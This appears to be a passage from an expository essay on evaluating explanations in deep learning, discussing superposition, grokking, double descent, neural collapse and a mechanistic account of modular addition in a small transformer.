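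None of this explains polysemantic neurons yet. Rotating the model's m hidden numbers and adjusting the weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged, so it is arbitrary whether any one of those numbers responds to several features. Shi and colleagues show that neurons can respond to several features even when the features don't overlap and there is room for all of them. If two features at right angles each lie along one neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features.

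Elhage and colleagues therefore built another model with a ReLU in the hidden layer, which makes individual neurons matter, and trained it to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were always active, each neuron served one feature. When features were active a tenth of the time, a few neurons served several, and when they were active one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Only this less famous model reproduces the phenomenon.

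By Batterman and Rice's standard, the results are mixed. Features still share dimensions when the toy model is changed, but the conditions under which they start to share and the shapes they form are different. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who repeated many of the experiments, found that the conditions for superposition change considerably when ReLU is replaced with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a version by Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic objective, where features can share dimensions only if their distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, as rare features do. That version tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead of small shapes like pentagons. All of these versions are still toy models, and they differ much more from a language model than from each other.

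### What carried over to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. Their best evidence was that the toy model's behaviour matched what researchers had already seen in real networks. In InceptionV1, an image network, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which they suggested is because later layers detect rarer things. In language models, the first layer's neurons are extremely polysemantic. They suggested that this layer separates the uses of a single token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that these uses are also rare.

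Both suggestions are reasonable, but they accommodate results that were already known, and do so rather flexibly. The rarity of the features was inferred from what each layer probably does, not measured. The toy model would have fitted just as well if the polysemantic neurons had been in the early layers of the image network and the late layers of the language model.

A better argument for superposition is based on how many facts language models store. Elhage and colleagues point out that these include facts about people with only modest public presences, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A layer is unlikely to have a spare dimension for each of them. This makes superposition plausible in general, though a model could also spread such facts over many layers or store them in some form other than directions.

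Researchers have tried to find the features directly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. If superposition is right, the learned directions should be the features. People can describe many of these directions in words, and adding or removing one can change what the model writes. Shi and colleagues conclude that the directions are useful for detecting and altering some concepts. These findings support the idea that directions are often a better unit of analysis than neurons.

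Finding many directions with a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, because the researcher decides how many directions the autoencoder will learn. Some of those directions may also be fragments or mixtures of features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that even a narrow autoencoder will split or mix features that often occur together. High scores on the usual tests don't help much either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of those tests.

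Researchers sometimes assume superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a "widely accepted explanation" of polysemanticity and uses it to generate the data for its own analysis. This is legitimate for studying autoencoders, but the results can't count as evidence for superposition.

In a rival explanation, polysemantic neurons are an accident of initialization. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features, so that every feature could have its own neuron. Random starting parameters can still place several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. Like superposition, this is a how-possibly explanation, and it is about as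 good a one.

If polysemanticity fell when the layer was widened, that would fit both superposition and accidental sharing. More neurons would relieve a shortage of room, but they would also make accidents rarer. If 100 features each landed on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, there would be about one such pair in every two networks. A good deal of sharing where there is plainly room to spare would count against superposition.

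More recent work has raised doubts about how to measure the phenomenon. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that the GPT-2 neurons most active for one class of film review overlap by more than 60% with those most active for the other, and treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity. That conclusion seems premature, because a neuron that responded to film reviews in general would produce the same overlap. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related problem. A neuron that is active for two meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word, but common measures of superposition would count it as representing two concepts.

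According to a September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) of Anthropic call interference a central issue for understanding a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. But superposition remains a how-possibly explanation for any particular neuron, including the one that responds to animal faces and cars.

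### A toy theory of grokking

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), which came out a few months before *Omnigrok*, uses a toy model of grokking that is simple enough to support some theory. The model learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It represents each number i by an embedding Eᵢ, a list of adjustable values. To add two numbers, it sums their embeddings and passes the result to a small network, the decoder, which gives the answer.

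Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the learned embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so if it outputs 14 for 6 + 8, it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues call such a set of four embeddings a parallelogram. If all the embeddings lie evenly spaced along a line, every possible parallelogram is present and the model can generalize perfectly.

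They then replaced the real training process with a simpler one that involves only the embeddings. It reduces the average of

|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all pairs of training examples with i + j = m + n, divided by the overall size of the embeddings. Under this process, each independent way in which the embeddings can depart from a line shrinks as e^(−λt), with its own rate λ. The slowest rate, which they call λ₃, sets the time needed to form the line, roughly 1/λ₃. (λ₁ and λ₂ are always zero, because shifting or stretching a line leaves it a line.) With too few training examples λ₃ is zero as well, and the line never forms.

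The theory puts this threshold at about 40% of the table, or 22 of the 55 possible sums. When Liu and colleagues trained toy networks, the time to form a good representation changed sharply at about the same point. Above the threshold, more data makes λ₃ larger, so the line should form sooner. This agrees with what Power and colleagues saw in the original experiments. The predicted number of steps followed the same trend as the measured number, but the values didn't match.

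This is a good result, but two assumptions limit it. First, the model adds the embeddings by design, whereas a transformer has to learn how to combine its inputs. Second, the delay in grokking is the difference between the time to memorize the training data and the time to form the line, and the simplified process gives only the latter because it leaves out the decoder.

Liu and colleagues relied on experiments to explain the delay in generalization. They varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, and called a run grokking if it reached 90% accuracy on held-out data at least 1,000 steps after reaching it on the training data. If the decoder learned much faster than the embeddings, the model only memorized. Grokking occurred between the settings that led to memorization and those that led to prompt generalization. They concluded that grokking probably comes from badly tuned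 settings.

Miller and colleagues found grokking in Gaussian processes, which have no embeddings of this kind to rearrange, so the account cannot cover those cases. It could still correctly explain grokking in arithmetic.

### Tests of transfer

To get beyond a how-possibly explanation, researchers have to test the toy model's account in the full system. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, usefully recommends working out what pattern the account predicts in a realistic model, varying a setting that should change the pattern, and varying another that should not. The last step is a negative control, which people often skip.

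The most direct test is to remove the proposed cause and see whether the effect goes away. Liu and colleagues did something like this in a transformer learning addition modulo 53. When they applied heavy dropout to the decoder, randomly switching off parts of it during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared. This fits the idea that the decoder had been memorizing too easily, although dropout also changes other things about training.

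Removing superposition from a language model is harder, because nobody can make rare features common without changing the language, but researchers can change the architecture instead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of connections fixed. On small logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all where neurons had represented many features. This is encouraging, but adding neurons would also reduce the number of features that share a neuron by accident. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

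Retraining a network with only the random seed changed would help to show whether unrelated features share neurons because of superposition or by accident of initialization. In the toy model, features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, so the data influence which features share. If that holds in real networks, the same unrelated features should often share neurons across seeds, whereas the groupings should mostly change if sharing is an accident.

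Each control should also have an effect in the same direction in both systems, and of similar size if the explanation predicts sizes. The toy theory of grokking clearly fails this test. In the transformer, a certain amount of weight decay on the decoder made generalization much faster, which Liu and colleagues say is "contrary to the toy model". They suspect the difference comes from the size of the embeddings, which had 256 dimensions in the transformer and only one in these toy experiments. They may be right, but weight decay is one of the main influences on grokking, so a theory that gets the direction of its effect wrong has left out something important.

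The case of superposition is less clear-cut. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to cause mistakes. It reduced superposition in the toy model, though Elhage and colleagues had to allow changes 80% as large as the input to eliminate it. Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training could increase the effective number of features in trained networks when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare. But Bereska and colleagues counted features with sparse autoencoders, so it is hard to tell whether the toy model or the count is wrong.

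Two systems can produce the same curve for different reasons, so comparing how they produce it is also useful. If embeddings explain grokking, the right structure should appear in them when the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues saw no structure in the transformer's embeddings while it was overfitting, then a circle, the natural arrangement for modular addition, as it reached perfect accuracy. This supports the theory. But they relied on two-dimensional plots, which can miss structure, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that generalization occurs only when structure exists. Following the mechanism inside the network would be a stronger check.

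The toy-model account of superposition should be tested in real models by how much features overlap, not by whether they form pentagons. The basic account does not depend on any particular shape. Shi and colleagues report that toy models with correlated features produce clusters and rings instead, which look more like the arrangements in language models. The account's predictions depend on how often each feature is active and how much it matters to the loss. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating these two quantities in real models as an open problem. With good estimates, one could calculate how much overlap the toy model predicts for a given layer and compare it with the overlap measured there.

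## Judging an explanation derived mathematically in a simplified setting

Simulating a toy model shows what happens only at the settings tried, while a derivation produces a formula that covers every setting. From the formula we can see which quantities matter, whether each increases or decreases the effect, and where the behaviour changes. The calculation for storing two features in one number is a small example. It gave the threshold exactly, whereas training runs alone would have located it only roughly.

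Experiments, rather than a closer check of the proof, can show whether a real network meets the formula's assumptions. Double descent is a good case to practise on because mathematicians have solved several simplified versions exactly, and their results differ on whether larger models are better.

### The double descent curve

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) reported that test error starts to fall again once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, a point they call the interpolation threshold. The error typically ends up below the bottom of the U.

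Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network with a random first layer that never changes, so training sets only the second layer's N weights. When many sets of weights fitted the data equally well, they took the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. The test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the network was useless as a classifier. As N grew further, the error eventually fell below that of every smaller network, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. They saw a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 images, with the threshold at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 images times ten classes), or only about 50 hidden neurons.

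Belkin and colleagues suggested that a larger network can fit the data exactly in more ways, so the exact fit with the smallest weights has smaller weights and is smoother. When they fitted ten points with random features, the overall size of the weights was about 695 on their scale with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. The idea is sensible, and they made it precise for data without noise, but it doesn't give the height of the peak or show what the peak depends on.

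The effect was also much older than its name. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. They varied the number of examples instead of the size of the model. Opper and colleagues proved a version in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look a lot like the 2018 ones. Some of this early work found no peak for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. So an explanation has to involve how the model chooses its fit, not just the number of parameters.

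### Deriving the peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the curve for linear regression. In their simplest version, each example has p independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, which they call isotropic features. The answer is

y = x₁β₁ + … + x_pβ_p + noise

where the noise has variance σ² and the squares of the true coefficients β add up to r². The model sees n examples and estimates the coefficients by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution if there are several. Excess risk is its average squared error on new examples, not counting the noise in those examples, which nobody could predict. With independent inputs of variance 1, this is simply the squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients.

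When p is smaller than n, there is one best fit. It is right on average, so all its error comes from noise in the training answers. In any direction where the training inputs hardly vary, even a little noise changes the coefficients a lot. As p approaches n, such a direction almost always exists. For normally distributed inputs, the average excess risk is σ²p/(n − p − 1).

When p is larger than n, infinitely many fits are exact. The smallest one is a combination of the n training inputs, so it can recover only the part of β that lies in the n-dimensional space they span. By symmetry, this part holds a share n/p of r² on average, and the rest, r²(1 − n/p), is lost. Noise does less harm as p grows, though, because the fit can spread it over more coefficients. Its contribution is σ²n/(p − n − 1). With a single training example, this is a tenth of σ² when p = 12 and a hundredth when p = 102.

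Write γ for p/n, the ratio of parameters to examples, and let both numbers grow. The excess risk approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

Hastie and colleagues proved this limit without requiring the inputs to be normally distributed. They also recall that the minimum-norm solution is a natural choice because gradient descent on the squared error reaches it when all coefficients start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs, so the coefficients stay in the space those inputs span, and the smallest exact fit is the only exact fit in that space.

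With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formula gives these values:

| γ | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

At γ = 1 the risk is infinite. The formula improves on the simulations because it separates the two sources of error and shows that the peak comes entirely from noise, so there is no peak if σ² is zero.

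### Whether larger models are best

The same table contradicts the 2018 report's claim that the best models beyond the threshold outperform the best ones below it. Beyond the threshold, the risk is lowest at γ ≈ 1.8, where it is about 3.5, and any model with fewer than about 0.78n parameters has a lower risk. As γ grows further, the risk rises back towards 5, the risk of always predicting zero.

The left side of the curve is wrong too. In double descent, test error falls at first, but here the risk starts at zero and rises all the way to the threshold, because the model's inputs are always exactly the ones that determine the answer. A small γ therefore means an easy problem with few unknowns, and increasing γ makes the problem harder as well as the model larger. Belkin and colleagues kept the problem fixed and enlarged only the model.

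Hastie and colleagues come closer to that experiment with a misspecified version, in which the answer also depends on inputs left out of the model. These unobserved inputs behave like extra noise. If the observed inputs carry a share κ of the signal, the earlier formula applies with r² replaced by r²κ and σ² by σ² + r²(1 − κ), plus a further r²(1 − κ) for the signal that no fit to the observed inputs could capture. A larger model includes more of the inputs, so κ should rise with γ. One of the curves they plot uses 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−1.5).

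With σ² = 1 and r² = 5 as before, the excess risk now falls from 5 to about 4.9 at γ = 0.1, rises above 28 on either side of the threshold, and falls to about 4.3 near γ = 3.5. So there are two descents, and the lower minimum is past the threshold. But the best model improves on always predicting zero by only about 13%. The risk is also back up to 4.6 by γ = 10, so this version does not show that the largest models are best.

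That conclusion does hold in their latent space model, where a few hidden variables determine the answer and every input is a noisy measurement of those same variables. Each extra input helps average out the noise. With natural settings, the risk falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters, which is the behaviour people associate with neural networks.

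All these versions of the model have the peak, so its derivation doesn't depend much on what the inputs are like. The advantage of very large models appears only under an assumption about the data, that the extra inputs keep supplying information about the factors that matter for the prediction. Someone who cites Hastie and colleagues for an explanation of double descent may mean the peak, the second minimum or the success of enormous models, and these need different assumptions.

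### Regularization removes the peak

If the peak comes from directions in which the data poorly constrain the fit, constraining the fit there should remove the peak. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the squared error. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that with the best choice of λ, more data never increases expected test error in linear regression with isotropic normal inputs, and neither does a larger model when the model sees a random projection of such inputs. These results hold for finite models and datasets, not only in a limit.

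Their formulas show how the penalty works. The square of a singular value, s², measures how much the training data vary in one direction. Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as inputs, that direction adds σ²/s² to the risk. With the best penalty, it adds σ²/(s² + λ), where λ = pσ²/r² and p is the number of inputs. In one of their examples, p is 500, σ² is 0.25 and r² is 1, so λ is 125. A direction with s² = 0.01 would then add 25 to the risk without the penalty, but only 0.002 with it.

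Size still matters after tuning. In the misspecified model with shrinking returns, Hastie and colleagues found that tuned ridge regression does best at around γ = 1, where the untuned version does worst. This is consistent with the theorem that larger is never worse, because the theorem assumes that each added dimension carries an equal share of the signal on average. More data can also hurt, even with tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-input problem, with noise in only one input's answers, where the risk of tuned ridge regression rises from under 8.157 with one example to over 8.179 with two.

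They then moved from linear models to five-layer convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed double descent as the networks grew wider. When they chose the best weight decay separately for each width, the error fell almost steadily. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, for modular arithmetic with some wrong answers in the training data, choosing the right amount of regularization may help more than enlarging the network.

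This may be why the curve is rare in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models' or vision transformers' performance changes with size, and they suggest regularization as the reason. Alternatively, some models may never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many of the networks then used on it had.

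### An objection to counting parameters

The horizontal axis of a double descent plot usually shows the number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that parameters can be added in different ways, and that the older, non-neural examples switch from one way to another exactly at the peak.

The switch is easiest to see in the experiment with decision trees, which make predictions by applying a series of tests to the input. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. When it could grow no further, they averaged the predictions of an increasing number of fully grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Test error either fell steadily or followed a U-shaped curve as they added leaves, and it fell steadily as they added trees. They could shift or remove the peak by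 changing when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

The switch is not obvious in linear regression. Curth and colleagues show that when the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares fitted to n new features, which summarize the original p without using the target values. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at n, and further parameters only improve the summaries. By varying the number of summaries and the number of excess original features separately, they moved the peak away from p = n and in some cases produced several peaks.

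"A U-turn on Double Descent" proposes counting effective parameters instead of raw parameters. Every method it studies predicts with a weighted sum of the training answers. The effective number is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. If a method averages the answers of the k nearest training examples, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. When test error is plotted against this number, the second descent folds back and the curves look like ordinary Us.

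In the basic formula of Hastie and colleagues, this effective number is n times the noise term divided by σ², which equals n/9 at both γ = 10 and γ = 0.1. A model with ten parameters per example is therefore exactly as sensitive to noise as one with ten examples per parameter. This makes the second descent much less mysterious. But the count is proportional to part of the error it is supposed to explain, so it seems fairer to call it a clearer way of stating the derivation than a competing explanation.

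Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. A researcher can enlarge a deep network by widening every layer, with no switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees. Width may still combine several kinds of complexity, but their results don't establish that.

### Neural collapse in a model without data

The simplified problem used to explain double descent keeps the data and simplifies the network, whereas the usual derivation of neural collapse removes the data and keeps only the end of the network.

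Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They kept training image classifiers after the networks had fitted the training set, and tracked the last-layer features, which are the numbers a network computes just before its final, linear step. As training continued, the features of all training images in a class moved towards the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and spread as far apart as possible, and the weights of the final step lined up with them. In this arrangement, the angle between any two class means is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The researchers found this pattern in three kinds of network and on seven datasets, and suggested that it helps networks generalize.

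Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed a solvable version in *Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2020). It rests on the idea that a large network can give any training image nearly any features it likes, so one might as well treat the features as free variables and optimize them directly. A common form of this unconstrained features model minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ loss(Whᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)|hᵢ|² ] + (μ/2)|W|²

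where hᵢ is the feature vector of image i, yᵢ is its class, W holds the weights of the final step, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties on size.

It takes only a few lines to show that classes collapse. Hold W at its best value and consider two images of cats. Each one's features must minimize the same expression, loss(Wh, cat) + (λ/2)|h|². For the usual losses this expression is strictly convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. So both images get the same features. Spreading the class means apart takes a longer proof, but the idea is that long vectors cost something, so with equally large classes the cheapest way to tell them apart is to space them evenly. (If the penalties are too strong, everything shrinks to zero instead.)

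The solution depends only on the number of classes, the number of images in each, and the penalties, not on the photographs or the layers that process them. The model therefore implies the same collapse even if we shuffle the labels so that "cat" is attached to random pictures. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), Zhu and colleagues found that real networks trained on randomly labelled photographs also collapsed, provided they were large enough.

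This is a successful prediction, and good evidence that collapse has more to do with how flexible networks minimize a penalized loss than with what they learn about the objects in the images. It also means the derivation can't explain generalization, because a network trained on random labels can do no better than chance on new images, yet its features collapse in the same way as those of a network that generalizes well. Hui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), after their experiments showed collapse on training images but not on test images.

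Since 2024, researchers have been adding back parts that the simplified setting leaves out. Hong and Ling, in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), analysed networks with two and three layers that take real inputs. For two layers, whether the best solution collapses depends on the number of examples, the dimension of the data and the signal-to-noise ratio. They also proved that a collapsed network can still generalize badly if the signal is weak.

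Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024), went further and covered the whole course of training. Their networks have a wide first layer and are trained by gradient descent with weight decay, so the penalty applies to the parameters, as in practice, instead of to the features. But the proof also assumes that the networks end in at least two linear layers, which most image classifiers don't have.

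Adding layers to the model can also break the explanation. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (2024), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli kept the free features but put several nonlinear layers after them. With many classes, collapse was no longer the best solution, because arrangements that use fewer dimensions have a lower loss. Real networks have many layers and still tend to collapse, so they can't be collapsing only because collapse has the lowest loss. The path gradient descent takes probably matters too.

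### A proof that grokking can happen

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2024), by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, does focus on the course of training. They multiplied a network's starting parameters by a large number α and used a small weight decay λ. Early in training, such a network fits the training data while behaving almost like a linear model with fixed features. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the parameters, as in *Omnigrok*, and they reach ordinary size at about t = (ln α)/λ. Lyu and colleagues proved that the network stays close to the early solution until just before this time, and soon afterwards moves to a different kind of solution, with small parameters or a wide gap between classes. The proof therefore adds to the earlier estimate a description of the network before and after the change, but it does not guarantee that the change is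 an improvement. They also built tasks that suit the early solution better, so that test accuracy falls late in training, and called this misgrokking. The proof relies heavily on the large α, so the theorem gives only a how-possibly explanation for the division network, whose starting parameters were not enlarged in this way.

### Finding the assumption that does the work

To audit a derivation, start by listing its assumptions, including the ones that look like mere conveniences. For the linear model these include independent inputs, noise in the answers, a model that sees every relevant input, the minimum-norm fit, and features that don't change during training. Then change one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives. The published variants make this fairly easy for double descent:

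| Change to the basic linear model | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| No noise, all inputs visible | No peak |
| No noise, some inputs hidden | The peak returns |
| Best ridge penalty for each size | No peak |
| All inputs measure a few hidden variables | Risk can keep falling as the model grows |
| Inputs pass through a random, purely nonlinear layer | Same limiting risk |

The peak requires something that acts like noise and a fit with no regularization to stabilize it. It depends much less on the inputs being independent. The last row is a theorem by Hastie and colleagues for a layer of random weights, and it gives some reason to think the result is not limited to linear inputs.

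Once we know which assumption the result depends on, we can test only that one in a real network. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) tests the role of noise by training ResNet18, a standard image network, at different widths on photographs with 0, 10 or 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. The peak in test error grew with the share of wrong labels, as the formula implies.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a peak on CIFAR-100 without any deliberately wrong labels, and takes this as a sign that double descent depends on how complex the dataset is. The result is still compatible with a role for noise, because in the misspecified model, whatever a network can't capture behaves like noise. We should therefore expect a peak on hard data even when the labels are correct. But this broader meaning of noise makes the theory harder to refute. A better test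 would make the images easier to classify without changing the labels, and check whether the peak shrinks.

The ResNet18 experiments also show an effect of noise that the linear model misses. In the formula, noise makes the peak higher but leaves it at p = n, whereas wrong labels moved the networks' peak to larger widths, because noisy data are harder to fit exactly. So the number of parameters doesn't determine where the peak is. As in the linear model, the peak seems to come where the network can only just fit its training data.

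*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes an earlier hypothesis based on this idea. The hypothesis replaces the number of parameters with effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. If this is well below or well above the actual number of examples, increasing it should lower the test error. If the two are about equal, increasing it may raise or lower the error. The hypothesis accounts for the shift and also covers longer training, which raises the effective complexity without adding parameters. But it gives no formula for the height of the peak and doesn't specify how close "about equal" is, so it is easier to satisfy than the result it generalizes.

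Simon and colleagues ask that a theory of deep learning be explicit about where it stops applying. Hastie and colleagues do this by explaining that their linear model, which has fixed features, corresponds to a network only under "lazy training", when the parameters hardly move from their starting values, and that learning the features could change the results significantly. This limit is less of a concern for the peak, because Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak in convolutional networks that learned all their layers, and removed it with weight decay. Weight decay does more in such a network than in ridge regression, so their result supports applying the linear model's explanation there, though imperfectly.

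The claim that the largest models do best has had no comparably direct test. It depends on extra features being fresh measurements of the same few hidden variables, but a trained network learns its features. A researcher could train networks of several widths, freeze them, and fit a minimum-norm regression to their last-layer features using new examples. The general theorem of Hastie and colleagues gives the risk from how much the features vary in each direction and how the true coefficients line up with those directions. Both can be estimated, though estimating the coefficients would take a large separate sample. If the calculated risk fell with width and matched the measured error, this would give some support to the latent space model as an account of real networks. If the measured error fell but the calculated risk didn't, the benefit of size would have to come from something the linear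 model leaves out.

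## Judging an explanation that identifies a mechanism inside the network

To identify a mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the parts of the network they want to explain, whereas they can build a toy model or derive a formula without looking inside that network.

The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a part by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The part is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when researchers remove everything else. A proposed mechanism should pass both tests, and removing the same number of randomly chosen parts should harm the behaviour much less.

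Researchers can also swap activations between two runs. Suppose we suspect that one layer of a network holds the sum of two numbers. We run the network on 2 + 3 and on 4 + 4, and copy that layer's activations from the second run into the first. If we are right, the answer should change from 5 to 8. Swapping gives the later layers values that occur in normal use, whereas zeroing activations can put a network into a state that never otherwise arises.

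Both kinds of test can mislead. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change little, although both belong to the mechanism. Removing a part can also disrupt the rest of the network, so that the behaviour disappears for reasons unrelated to what the part normally does.

### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 parameters adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorized these within about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on the other sums approached 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

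The network treats numbers as angles. A clock face with 12 numbers shows how this works. To add 9 and 5, whose sum is 2 modulo 12:

1. Place both numbers on the circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The embeddings hold the cosine and sine of each angle, (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. Combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

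   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The next step scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The second step requires multiplication. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can do this because it multiplies what it takes from a token by a weight that also depends on the tokens. In this network, two of the four heads compute such products, and the layer of neurons after them completes the calculation.

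With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the network uses five circles with different spacings. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 apart on the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer's total score would be 5 and this wrong answer's about 1.4.

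Much of the evidence comes from the parameters and activations. Only six of the 56 possible spacings, or frequencies, are noticeable in the embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of those. Each of the five needs a cosine and a sine, so the algorithm should use ten directions in the neurons' activations. Those ten directions describe the map from the neurons to the scores with an error under 0.55%. Along each one, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounts for 93 to 98% of the variation in the neurons' output.

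Ablation shows that the ten directions are both sufficient and necessary. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those directions, the test loss halved, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, and when they removed only those, it rose to 5.27, slightly worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Zeroing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3. A network that had only lost information would do no worse than guessing if its outputs accounted for the missing information, so much of that increase must come from disrupting the remaining computation.

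The algorithm describes the network incompletely. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well. Because simplifying the network improved its loss, it must also contain something the algorithm leaves out, though this seems to be mostly noise.

Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which differed from network to network. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used some variation of this algorithm. But the formula sometimes fit poorly. It accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores of a network trained on 80% of the table.

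### Why training found the algorithm late

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track it during training with two measures. The restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it is low when the algorithm works. The excluded loss is the error on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, and it is low when the network can still rely on memorized answers.

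| Steps | Phase | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Training loss and excluded loss fall, test loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss drops suddenly and the parameters shrink sharply |

The algorithm was therefore developing for thousands of steps while the test loss stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) summarizes this work and attributes the flat test loss to noise from the memorized solution, which hampers the general one until cleanup. This is a good explanation of why the improvement looks sudden.

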